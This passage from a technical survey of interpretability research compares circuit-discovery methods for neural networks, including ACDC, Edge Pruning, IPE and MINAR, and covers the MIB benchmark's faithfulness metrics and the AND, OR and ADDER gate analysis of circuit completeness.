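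One remedy is to shrink the graph first. *APP* removes unpromising attention heads with a pruning method that takes little compute, then runs path patching on the rest. The pruning score multiplies the size of each weight by how much the weight's input differs between the clean and corrupted prompts. Heads that behave the same on both score close to zero. *APP* keeps every head that survives either this pruning or a standard version that uses only clean prompts. *APP* reduced the number of heads to search by 56% on average and the computation by 60% to 93%.

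*APP* uses a relative threshold for path patching. A head enters the circuit if its effect exceeds the average by a set number of standard deviations, between 1 and 2.5, with a slightly stricter limit for early layers. The effect must also meet an absolute minimum, because some head will stand out from the average even when no head matters. The main risk is in the first stage, pruning, because path patching can't recover a head that pruning has removed.

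### What ACDC recovered

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that other researchers had found by hand. For the task of completing a range of years, it selected 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. All 68 were in the hand-made circuit, and they covered all five of its component types. On IOI, it found nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. These nine heads were enough to do the task.

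The nine heads did not include the negative name movers. A search with a lower threshold (0.00398 instead of 0.0575) kept 443 edges and found those heads, but it also found others, such as 9.2 and 11.11, that aren't in the hand-made circuit.

To compare the methods more systematically, Conmy and colleagues varied the threshold and scored how well each method separated circuit edges from other edges, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. They included two older pruning methods that they had adapted to the task: Subnetwork Probing, which learns which components to keep, and HISP, which ranks components by their gradients.

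| Hand-made circuit | ACDC with KL divergence | ACDC with the task's own metric | Subnetwork Probing with KL divergence | HISP with KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Range of years | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.823 | 0.789 |

ACDC did best on all three circuits with KL divergence, but with the task's own metric it performed at about chance on two of them. Searching for a higher logit difference can produce a circuit that does the task better than the full model. On IOI, some small circuits reached a logit difference above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model. Components that lower the right answer's logit don't help to increase the logit difference, and with this metric ACDC missed the negative name movers at every threshold.

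The choice of ablation method mattered just as much. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced removed signals with zeros, but scored only 0.679 and 0.200 when it replaced them with corrupted values.

These scores depend on how accurate the hand-made circuits are. Wang and colleagues described connections between groups of heads, and Conmy and colleagues turned each one into edges between every head in one group and every head in the other. The resulting IOI circuit has 1,041 edges, and the model probably doesn't use all of them. An algorithm that correctly leaves out an unused edge still loses points. On the Python task, ACDC improved on the earlier work by showing how head 1.0 connects to the other heads. The researchers who found that circuit had later added head 1.0 because it helped performance.

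### Following the largest contributions

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, avoid patching altogether. The nodes of their graph are the states of the residual stream at each token position, before and after each MLP. The edges are the vectors that attention heads, MLPs and skip connections add to these states. From one forward pass and a threshold τ, the method builds a graph for a single prediction:

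1. Start from the final state at the last position.
2. Calculate what share of this state each incoming vector accounts for.
3. Keep the vectors with a share above τ and move to the states they come from.
4. Repeat until there is nothing left to follow.

The share of a vector z in a state y depends on how close z is to y:

closeness of z = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖)

share of z = (closeness of z) / (total closeness of all vectors entering y)

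Here ‖y‖ is the sum of the absolute values of y's entries. If y has a single entry and is the sum of 3 and 1, the closeness values are 3 and 1, so the shares are 75% and 25%. But if the incoming values are 10, −9 and 1, they add up to 2. The 10 and the −9 are both further from 2 than 2 is from zero, so each gets a share of zero and the 1 gets 100%. Large contributions that cancel are therefore left out of the graph, even if corrupting one would change the output completely.

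The shares are also local. In the four-edge example, a has only one input, so in → a would have a share of 100% and would be kept at any threshold once a → out was in the graph. The influence formula for attribution graphs multiplies shares along each path, but this method applies the same threshold at every step, however little the current state contributes to the output. The shares also depend on how finely each component is split. Ferrando and Voita split attention into a separate vector for every head and source position but leave each MLP whole, so the MLPs generally have larger shares. They suggest that different thresholds might be appropriate but did not try them.

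The method took five seconds on IOI, while ACDC took eight minutes. It needs no corrupted prompts, so it works on any text. Ferrando and Voita applied it to 1,000 ordinary sentences in Llama 2-7B and found that heads that attend to the previous token, or that join the pieces of a word, matter for many kinds of prediction.

However, the method can't separate what is specific to a behaviour from what the model always does without a corrupted prompt. The IOI graphs contained most of the known heads, but also several heads that appeared for almost every prompt. The extra heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for sentences with three different names. *The Same But Different* (2024), which compares how language models process different languages, uses both this method and path patching, and notes that this method tends to find larger circuits with more generic components.

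### Building up complete paths

The search in IPE, the method of Brunello and colleagues for measuring single paths, also works backwards, but it keeps track of whole paths:

1. Put the output node in a queue as the first partial path.
2. Take a partial path from the queue and extend it by each node that could come before it.
3. Measure the effect of each extended path on the output, and discard those below the threshold.
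4. Save a path if it has reached the input, and otherwise return it to the queue.
5. Stop when the queue is empty.

The maximum path length is usually the number of layers. Brunello and colleagues search backwards because finding the effect of a path that starts at the input and stops halfway requires running the rest of the model. They tried estimating this effect with gradients, but the estimates were poor in the lower layers.

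IPE measures a partial path that begins at a node m by removing or corrupting everything that m sends along it, which covers all the routes into m at once. The search assumes that no complete path through m contributes more than the partial path does. Suppose one route into m adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3. The partial path from m has an effect of 0, so the search discards it and never examines either route, although each has a large effect. The assumption is safe if every effect is linear and has the same sign, but researchers have found strong negative components in the best-understood circuits.

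IPE also fails on the OR gate, but in a different way. The partial path from the gate to the output has an effect of 1 and passes the test. Removing either input alone changes nothing, so the search drops both inputs. ACDC would have kept one of them.

Lowering the threshold makes the search more thorough, but the number of paths grows exponentially. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a threshold of 10⁻⁴ recovered 97.5% of the nodes in the hand-made circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. To compare their results with those of edge-based methods, Brunello and colleagues scored each edge by summing the scores of all the paths through it. An edge on many weak paths can therefore outrank an edge on one strong path. The sum also repeats the double counting seen in the toy network.

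### The longest path through each strong edge

MINAR, the method of He and colleagues, makes sure that the circuit is connected without testing any path. It needs a score for every edge and a number K:

1. Take the absolute value of each score and sort the edges from strongest to weakest.
2. Take the strongest edge that isn't yet in the circuit.
3. Among all complete paths that contain this edge, find the one with the largest total score, and add the whole path.
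4. Stop after doing this K times.

Finding the path with the largest total is hard in a general graph but easy in one without cycles. Working through the nodes in topological order gives the best path from the input to every node, and working backwards gives the best path from every node to the output. Each search takes time proportional to the number of nodes plus edges.

In the four-edge example with K = 1, MINAR picks the strongest edge, a → out, and adds in → a to connect it to the input. This gives a complete circuit through a, but in → a has the lowest score of the four edges. With K = 2, MINAR also adds the other route. The circuit usually has more than K edges because each step adds a whole path.

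MINAR ranks paths by their sums, so it has the bias towards long paths described above. In a transformer, where a component can read from any earlier layer, the best-scoring path would often pass through many unimportant components. He et al. used MINAR on networks in which signals mostly pass through the layers in order, so the complete paths differ less in length.

Their first test used the shortest-distance network mentioned earlier, which calculates distances from a starting point to the other points on a map of linked points. The Bellman-Ford algorithm does this in rounds. For each point, a round adds each neighbour's current distance to the length of the link between them and keeps the smallest total. The network has two layers, enough for two rounds. It was trained on a few maps of up to six points, with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, and the test maps had up to 200 points.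 For the corrupted input, He and colleagues set all link lengths to zero and swapped the values that mark the starting point and the other points.

MINAR reduced the network's 18,240 edges to the predicted 10-parameter circuit. The test loss, which measures relative error, was 0.0545 for the circuit alone, 0.0578 for the full network, and 21,870.68 for the network without the circuit. The circuit is therefore both sufficient and necessary. The size of the last figure means little, because the loss divides the true distance by the predicted one and so becomes very large when predictions are close to zero, as they probably are when the circuit is removed.

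He and colleagues also followed the circuit during training. The full network did well on the test maps after about 1,000 passes through the training data, but the 10 parameters of the final circuit did not work by themselves until about 3,000. A larger working circuit already existed at 1,000 passes, and further training removed its unnecessary parts. The smallest circuit in a finished network may therefore depend on the training penalty as well as the task.

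In a second experiment, the network also had to decide whether each point could be reached from the start. MINAR found a circuit with 11 edges, almost the same as before. The network had learned a shortcut. It multiplied its internal value for the distance by −0.2927 and added 2.6463, so a very large distance gave a negative result, meaning "unreachable". The full network got every test case right, so its accuracy did not reveal the shortcut. The circuit alone was right 98.3% of the time. With the circuit removed, the network's accuracy fell to 82.0%, the same as calling every point reachable.

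The third, harder test used a network with 99,712 edges that had learned seven graph algorithms and performed poorly on some of them. Ranking edges by the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight often worked better than EAP or EAP-IG, although it was the only score that had earlier failed to find the Bellman-Ford circuit. With K = 500, each circuit contained less than 1% of the edges. The circuits for three algorithms that use link lengths overlapped strongly, as did those for three tasks that rely on depth-first search.

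### Learning which edges to keep

All the methods so far make a series of separate decisions about edges or paths. Bhaskar and colleagues turn the choice into an optimisation problem over all edges at once. In their method, Edge Pruning, every edge from a node j to a node i has a mask z between 0 and 1, which blends the clean and corrupted signals:

input to i = sum over all earlier nodes j of [z × (j's current output) + (1 − z) × (j's corrupted output)]

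The model's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the masks. It minimises the KL divergence from the full model's output plus a penalty that pushes the share of removed edges, s, towards a target t:

penalty = λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

Training also adjusts the two multipliers to increase the penalty, which pushes the masks towards the target. The target rises gradually from zero. Each mask is a random value drawn from a range slightly wider than 0 to 1 and then clipped to between 0 and 1, so it can be exactly 0 or 1. When training ends, the method keeps edges with masks above a cut-off such as 0.5. Bhaskar and colleagues found it hard to remove enough edges with edge masks alone, so they added a mask for each node, which can remove all the node's outgoing edges at once.

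Training can account for combinations of edges, but it can get stuck. In the toy network, suppose we put a mask z on the edge from f0 to f1 and leave everything else clean. The input to f1 is then 2 + 4z, and f1 gives max(0, 4z − 2). As z falls from 1 to 0.5, the output falls from 8 to 6, and the gradient pushes z back up. Below 0.5, the output stays at 6 and the gradient is zero. If the penalty or random noise moves z below 0.5, the error gradient can't restore the edge. The random draws help because some will probably land above 0.5 again.

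On a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning matched the faithfulness of the next-best method with 2.65 times fewer edges. It also recovered the circuits of two compiled transformers perfectly. In CodeLlama-13B, it found two circuits for evaluating logical expressions, one for prompts with instructions and one for prompts with worked examples. Each used about 0.04% of the model's edges, or roughly 1,500, and performed as well as the full model. The larger circuit contained 62.7% of the smaller one's edges, and each worked well on the other's prompts.

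The main difficulty is memory use. Each node now receives its own mix of earlier outputs, so the model has to store every output separately instead of keeping a single running sum. Bhaskar and colleagues split the work for CodeLlama across several GPUs.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, extended the idea to individual weights. Their method, DiscoGP, learns a mask for every edge and every weight, and replaces removed parts with zeros. It combines three losses:

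total loss = faithfulness loss + λc × completeness loss + λs × sparsity loss

The faithfulness loss is low when the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, and the sparsity loss is low when few edges and weights remain. The completeness loss is low when everything outside the circuit does no better than guessing among the possible answers.

The completeness loss addresses the problem with OR gates. If the circuit contains only input q, p can still produce the right answer from outside it, which makes the completeness loss high. Moving p into the circuit lowers this loss but raises the sparsity loss, so the result depends on the weights λc and λs. After training, a search through the graph removes any parts with no connection to the input or the output.

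Masking weights alone doesn't simplify the graph. On IOI, Subnetwork Probing removed 98% of the weights in GPT-2 small but left every edge and 94% of the nodes in place. DiscoGP kept about 2% of the edges and 2% of the weights, and its circuit was right on every IOI test sentence. The rest of the model, with the circuit removed, was right 49% of the time, which is chance. ACDC's circuit had a similar number of edges but was right only 52% of the time. That comparison is unfair to ACDC because Yu and colleagues set everything outside the circuit to zero, while ACDC's edges had been chosen with the other signals set to corrupted values.

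Other researchers have gone back to masking nodes, which needs much less memory. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) learn masks for whole attention and MLP blocks, heads and single neurons in one training run. If a block's mask is off at the end of training, all the heads or neurons inside it are off too. Each node sends the same signal to every receiver, so the ordinary running sum still works. The method used 3 to 11 times less memory than earlier ones and ran on Llama 3.1-8B with a single 40 GB GPU.

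On IOI in GPT-2 small, a node-pruning method removed 76% of the heads and half of the MLPs, while Edge Pruning removed 43% of the heads and no MLPs. Both circuits were right about 95% of the time, but Edge Pruning's circuit stayed closer to the full model's output, with a KL divergence of 0.169 against 0.466. Comparing the methods by node count also favours node pruning, because Edge Pruning can delete most of a head's connections and the head still counts as present. A node circuit doesn't specify which of the remaining connections matter, so it can't identify the paths.

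### Paths that belong to one skill

A circuit that reproduces the model's answers on ordinary text will include more than the paths behind the behaviour of interest. In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to isolate the paths for a single skill by comparing circuits. In one of their examples, GPT-2 small predicts "question" after "Generate a question with a". Copying an earlier word explains part of this prediction, but the rest of the sentence and the final "a" also influence it.

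Their method runs ACDC on three versions of each text: the original, a version that keeps the background but not the skill, and a version with only the last token. It attributes a path to the skill if the path appears in the circuit for the original text but in neither of the others. It keeps every path that meets this condition in more than a fraction δ of the samples. Running three searches for each sample, or for each small batch, takes a lot of compute.

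Chen and colleagues tested the paths for each skill by removing all of them, between 325 and 622 per skill. The model then almost never gave its original answer, while removing 500 random paths had much less effect. Random paths are a weak comparison because most paths in a circuit may matter little. A fairer test would remove equally strong paths that belong to other skills.

The comparison checks only whether a path is present, so a path that falls just below ACDC's threshold in the background version counts as absent. The comparison would also discard a path that contributes to both the skill and the background. Where the model has an OR gate, ACDC might keep different inputs in different versions, which would make a shared mechanism look specific to one of them.

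There is a further problem with how the method separates the paths through an MLP. Chen and colleagues write the MLP's output for two inputs as:

MLP(p + q) = MLP(p) + MLP(q) + compensation

The compensation term is whatever the first two terms leave out, so the equation is always exact. In the toy network, neither input to f1 produces any output alone, so f1's whole output is compensation. The skill paths run only through the first two terms, so they would miss f1 entirely.

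### Predicting circuits from other circuits

Every method above starts again for each new behaviour. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, train a separate neural network to recognise circuit edges from examples. This network takes in each edge's clean and corrupted signals and the gradients from the clean run, exchanges information between edges that meet at the same component, and gives each edge a score. It can score a new model without further training, but a researcher still has to choose a cut-off.

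Exchanging information matters because the effects of two edges into the same component may not add up, as with f1 in the toy network. Tan and colleagues show that, for small changes in the signals, the interaction is approximately:

interaction ≈ (change on edge 1)ᵀ × Q × (change on edge 2)

Q contains the second derivatives of the metric with respect to the component's input. Scoring each edge separately cannot capture a term that depends on both changes. But like the curvature correction described earlier, the approximation would miss the sharp corner in f1.

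Training requires circuits that are known to be correct, and nobody has these for ordinary language models. Tan and colleagues therefore used small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, and added eight of their own. They developed the method on 25 combinations of model and task and tested it on 16 others. The median score for separating circuit edges from other edges was 0.946, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.926 without the exchange of information between edges. A second method, which learns edge masks separately for each model and task, scored 0.950.

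Exchanging information therefore helped only slightly, and the network did no better than a method that starts from scratch each time. The network's advantage would be speed, if it also worked on real language models. But the training circuits all come from short programs with a clean structure, and a model trained on ordinary text may have many redundant and cancelling paths that these circuits don't contain.

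## Testing whether the chosen subgraph is faithful and complete

Every selection method returns a circuit, even if the circuit explains nothing. The basic check is to run the circuit alone, with its own edges clean and all the others corrupted, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. A circuit can pass this check and still be incomplete, because the model may have a second mechanism that does the same job. To check for one, researchers remove the circuit and test whether the rest of the model can still do the task.

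### Scoring a circuit on its own

Marks and colleagues expressed the basic check as a ratio, which has become the usual definition of faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

Here m is the metric, usually the logit difference, averaged over many prompts. The empty circuit is the model with every edge corrupted. A circuit that does no better than the empty circuit scores 0, and one that matches the full model scores 1.

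Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4. The corrupted prompts favour the other answer, so the empty circuit has a logit difference of −2. A circuit with a logit difference of 2.5 has a faithfulness of (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75. If the researcher drops a head that was lowering the right answer's logit, as the negative name movers do in IOI, the logit difference might rise to 7. Faithfulness would then be 9 / 6 = 1.5, and it could go higher still because logit differences have no upper limit.

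A circuit that scores above 1 does the task better than the model it is supposed to explain. Whether that is a fault depends on what the researcher wants. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, point out that researchers had used faithfulness for two purposes. Some were looking for the parts that help the model do a task, and others for every part that affects the task, including those that make the model worse at it. Mueller and colleagues therefore defined two measures. Write f(k) for the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the model's edges:

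circuit performance ratio (CPR) = ∫ f(k) dk, from k = 0 to 1

circuit-model distance (CMD) = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, from k = 0 to 1

CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between that curve and 1, and the best value is 0. Both cover all circuit sizes, so a method's score doesn't depend on where a researcher sets the cut-off. MIB approximates the curve by measuring faithfulness at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges and joining the points with straight lines.

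Faithfulness errors in opposite directions cancel in CPR but not in CMD. If faithfulness is 0.5 over half the range of circuit sizes and 1.5 over the other half, CPR is 1, the same as for circuits that match the model at every size, while CMD is 0.5.

Neither measure gives much weight to small circuits. Sizes between 50% and 100% of the edges make up half of the area, while those below 2%, the ones a person could hope to understand, make up about 2%. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka attribution* that even a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25. Its faithfulness stays near 0 until the circuit includes half the edges and must then rise to 1 when it includes all of them, forming a triangle of area 0.5 × 1 / 2.

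### MIB's tasks and first results

Before MIB, researchers mostly chose their own tasks and metrics for testing new methods. MIB tests every method on the same models and prompts, with the same corrupted version of each prompt. Researchers can tune a method on public data, then upload their circuits for scoring on a private test set. For IOI, the private set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data. MIB also has a track for methods that locate concepts inside activations.

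The circuit track has four tasks: IOI, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The colour questions contain their own answers ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), so they test whether the model can handle the multiple-choice format. The corrupted versions change the letters or the order of the options. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues used each model only for the tasks it does reasonably well, so GPT-2 small is used only for IOI.

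Circuits made of different units can be compared by counting edges. A node counts as all of its outgoing edges, so if a circuit includes only a tenth of a node's neurons, that node counts as a tenth of its outgoing edges.

The table gives results for the three combinations of model and task that most entrants have tried. Each cell shows CPR, then CMD.

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, colour questions |
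|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| EAP | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 1.82 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.01 | 0.77 / 0.05 |
| Information flow routes | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.31 / 0.69 | 0.40 / 0.60 |
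| IPE, paths removed | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.47 / 0.53 |
| IPE, paths corrupted | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average among the methods that Mueller and colleagues tested. Circuits made of whole nodes did badly because each node uses up so many edges. The best node method had a CMD of 0.27 on IOI in GPT-2 small. Information flow routes usually beat the random ranking, but they had a worse CMD than random on IOI in Gemma and Llama.

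Exact edge patching did best of these methods on IOI in GPT-2 small but, surprisingly, had a CMD of 0.49 on the same task in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to contain a known IOI circuit and scored how well each method identified the circuit's edges, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Exact patching scored 0.28, and EAP-IG with blended activations scored 0.81. Exact patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, which may explain part of the gap. Another possible reason they give is the limitation described earlier, that exact patching tests each edge with all the others intact.

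Exact patching's CPR of 2.30 and CMD of 0.02 in the table must come from different circuits, because if both scores described the same circuits, CPR could differ from 1 by no more than the value of CMD. Presumably the CPR circuits take the edges that most help the right answer, and the CMD circuits take the edges with the largest effects in either direction. A method that scores well on both measures has ranked the edges usefully, but it hasn't necessarily found a single circuit that scores well on both.

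### How searching for whole paths compares

IPE is the only method in the table that scores complete paths rather than edges or nodes, so its results are the best available test of whether searching for paths finds better circuits. The comparison slightly disadvantages IPE, because MIB accepts only edge or node scores and Brunello and colleagues had to convert their path scores by adding them up on each edge.

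On IOI in GPT-2 small, the version of IPE that corrupts paths scored 2.24 and 0.02, almost as good as exact edge patching's 2.30 and 0.02. The version that removes paths scored only 0.72 and 0.28. Brunello and colleagues had expected this, because MIB judges circuits with corrupted inputs. Removing a path shows whether it matters for the task in general, but not whether it carries the difference between the original and corrupted prompts.

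On IOI in Qwen-2.5, IPE scored 0.35 and 0.57, not much better than random, while EAP-IG scored 1.63 and 0.01. Brunello and colleagues think their search found too few edges for a model of this size. With so many more possible paths, the search can keep testing paths that share the same edges and find few new edges. They suggest lowering the threshold or allowing more candidate paths.

This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it with a longer search. Exact edge patching, which doesn't search at all, also had a poor CMD on Qwen. IPE's poor CMD may therefore come partly from measuring exact effects one at a time, or on too few examples, and a longer search wouldn't fix that.

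IPE's match with the hand-made IOI circuit is also hard to interpret. IPE recovers 97.5% of the circuit's nodes but only 47.6% of its edges. Brunello and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of possible edges, which grows with the square of the number of nodes. But the list of known edges probably includes some that the model doesn't use, so IPE may have been right to leave some out.

### Higher scores on the leaderboard

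IPE was one of eight methods that three teams entered in a 2025 competition based on MIB. The other two teams improved on the baselines by combining or filtering existing scores, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025).

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the edge scores of several methods. Their best entry, the hybrid ensemble in the table, used EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG's scores. Over the three combinations, it raised the average CPR from 1.59 for EAP-IG to 1.83, while the average CMD stayed at 0.03. CPR improved and CMD did not partly because of how they tuned Edge Pruning. They chose the settings that minimised CMD − CPR, and since CPR varied by tenths and CMD by hundredths, the choice would have depended mostly on CPR.

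Nikankin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection*, kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how they chose edges. Because an edge can have a positive score on some examples and a negative one on others, they recomputed the scores on many random resamples of the training data and discarded edges whose sign kept changing. They then filled a fixed share of the circuit with the most positive edges and the rest with the edges whose scores were largest in magnitude. They made the selection with integer programming, which optimises all the choices together, instead of adding one edge at a time. The method gave some of the lowest CMD scores in the competition, including 0.02 and 0.01 on the two IOI tests in the table. However, it did worse than plain EAP on colour questions in Llama-3.1, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.09.

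In September 2026, the method from *Matryoshka attribution* took first place on the leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns a single ranking by training masks for circuits of randomly chosen sizes. In the earlier example, where the full model had a logit difference of 4 and the empty circuit −2, a faithfulness of 5.6 corresponds to a logit difference of 31.6, so the circuit would be very good at the task but wouldn't behave like the model.

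Arora and colleagues list this as a flaw of CPR, because very high scores at some circuit sizes can hide failures at others. They propose a measure called compactness, which is how often the circuit ranks the right answer above the corrupted one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. The range from 0.1% to 1% of the edges therefore has the same weight as the range from 10% to 100%.

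A month later, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, measured how much the overshoot matters. They added up 1 − CMD over MIB's twelve combinations of model and task, so a perfect method would score 12. The Matryoshka circuits scored 1.0, those from their own method, JuntaLearner, scored 9.1, and a random ranking would score roughly 3. So the Matryoshka circuits, which lead the table on CPR, are worse than random at matching the model's behaviour across sizes. Their strength is that their faithfulness rises early, while the circuits are still small. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues capped faithfulness at 1 and averaged it on a logarithmic scale, the Matryoshka circuits beat JuntaLearner's.

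The choice of summary score can also reverse the order of two methods on one task. In an example from Qwen3-1.7B, one ranking of components recovered the behaviour from the smallest circuits onwards. Another recovered none of it until the circuit held about 1% of the components, and then overshot. The second ranking scored slightly better on CPR and CMD, but its capped logarithmic average was 0.59, against 0.76 for the first. How researchers ablate the rest of the model can also change how methods rank, as a later section describes. For this reason, the software in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) runs six different checks on each circuit.

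### Taking the circuit out

All of these scores come from running the circuit alone. The opposite experiment corrupts the circuit and leaves everything else clean. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the resulting score "kill":

kill = (m(full model) − m(model with the circuit corrupted)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

If the effects of components simply added up, kill would equal faithfulness. For the IOI circuit, the effects given earlier are 4.75 for corrupting its 26 heads, 1.44 for corrupting the other 118 and 3.68 for corrupting all 144. Kill is therefore 4.75 / 3.68 = 1.29, while faithfulness is only 1 − 1.44 / 3.68 = 0.61. Corrupting the circuit has a larger effect than corrupting every head, but the circuit alone doesn't fully reproduce the behaviour.

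A high kill score can be misleading, because removing a general-purpose component would damage almost any task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore also corrupt the same circuit while the model does other tasks. Their "net" score is the kill score, capped at 1, minus the average damage to the other tasks. They compared rankings of attention heads on five tasks in each of three models, and averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale:

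| Ranking of heads | Faithfulness | Kill | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of single heads | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

EAP-IG was the best of MIB's original methods, but it ranks last here. In Qwen3-1.7B, its kill scores matched those of the strongest methods on four of the five tasks, yet its net scores were negative on three. It repeatedly selected the same heads for different tasks, and removing them did more harm elsewhere than to the target task.

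The table also shows that methods do best on the test that resembles their training. Matryoshka attribution learns by corrupting everything outside the circuit, which is how researchers measure faithfulness, and it falls behind on the kill test. JuntaLearner learns by corrupting groups of heads inside the circuit, and it beats exact patching only very slightly on average. All of these results cover only attention heads.

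### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Wang and colleagues originally defined completeness more strictly. A complete circuit should behave like the full model even after an experimenter removes the same set of components, K, from both. If the circuit lacks a backup mechanism that the model has, removing the main mechanism will break the circuit but not the model. The number of possible sets K is huge, and a small sample can miss the one that matters. Many researchers therefore just remove the whole circuit from the model and check whether it fails at the task, which is what the kill score measures.

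Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, worked out which edges each procedure misses. They describe a component's inputs as forming one of three gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes separately. They built a small transformer for each gate, with two attention heads feeding one nonlinear step. Each head outputs 1 in the AND and OR versions, and the heads output 1 and 1.5 in the ADDER version. Corrupting a head changes its output to 0.

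| Gate | Output with both heads clean | Fall after corrupting one head | Rise after restoring one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND: max(0, sum − 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR: 1 − max(0, 1 − sum) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER: sum | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 1 or 1.5 |

Corrupting clean activations (noising) reveals both inputs of an AND gate but neither input of an OR gate, because the other input keeps the output at 1. Restoring clean activations in a corrupted run (denoising) reveals both inputs of an OR gate but neither input of an AND gate. Both procedures find the inputs of an ADDER gate.

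Most discovery methods use noising. With noising, EAP misses OR gates entirely, since its gradients come from a run in which every other edge is intact. Edge Pruning, like ACDC, finds only one of an OR gate's inputs, and which one it finds depends on the starting values of the masks. With denoising, these methods have the same problems with AND gates.

This also shows why no single test can establish that a circuit includes everything. The smallest circuit with the best faithfulness contains every AND and ADDER input but only one input from each OR gate, so running a circuit alone can't reveal a missing OR input. Removing the circuit can't reveal a missing AND input, because the smallest circuit whose removal does the most damage contains every OR and ADDER input but only one from each AND gate.

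Chen and colleagues propose combining noising and denoising. For ACDC, they add an edge's effects under noising and denoising and compare the sum with the threshold. For EAP, they add the scores from the clean and corrupted gradients. This sum is twice the two-gradient average that Hanna and colleagues had found to work about as well as EAP-IG. One possible reason it works is that the slope at the clean input picks up AND gates and the slope at the corrupted input picks up OR gates. For Edge Pruning, they train separate sets of masks for noising and denoising and then average them, because the two objectives can conflict when trained together.

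Comparing the two circuits also shows which type of gate each edge belongs to. Edges that appear only in the noising circuit belong to AND gates, edges that appear only in the denoising circuit belong to OR gates, and edges that appear in both belong to ADDER gates. This works only if the two circuits are about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will contain ADDER edges that the denoising circuit is too small to include, and these will look like AND edges.

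Chen and colleagues tested the combined approach on IOI, completing a range of years, and a grammar task, all in GPT-2 small, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit hurt the model more than removing a noising circuit with the same number of edges. This difference was largest for EAP, as expected from the theory. Faithfulness hardly changed for ACDC and Edge Pruning but improved for EAP. Circuits from denoising alone were clearly less faithful.

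The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. Chen and colleagues generated 30 circuits per method with different seeds and counted the edges on which each pair disagreed. For 1,000-edge IOI circuits, the combined approach reduced the average disagreement by 90 edges for Edge Pruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP. This fits the idea that methods that keep only one input of an OR gate choose it more or less arbitrarily.

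Removing either one or two edges into the same component provided a check on the labels. For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one edge did very little damage, and for ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The labels were also consistent with the known IOI circuit. The inputs of an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates usually combined heads with different functions. For example, some induction heads needed input from both a duplicate token head and a previous token head.

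In real models, an edge can have a small effect in one direction and a large one in the other, so its type depends on a threshold. It also depends on the method used. ACDC found roughly equal numbers of each type, while EAP and Edge Pruning found far fewer OR edges. Adding the two effects biases combined circuits with few edges towards ADDER gates, because in the small transformers an ADDER input gets a total of 2 or 3, while AND and OR inputs get only 1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is mostly theoretical, because the combined circuits are generally no more faithful than the old ones.

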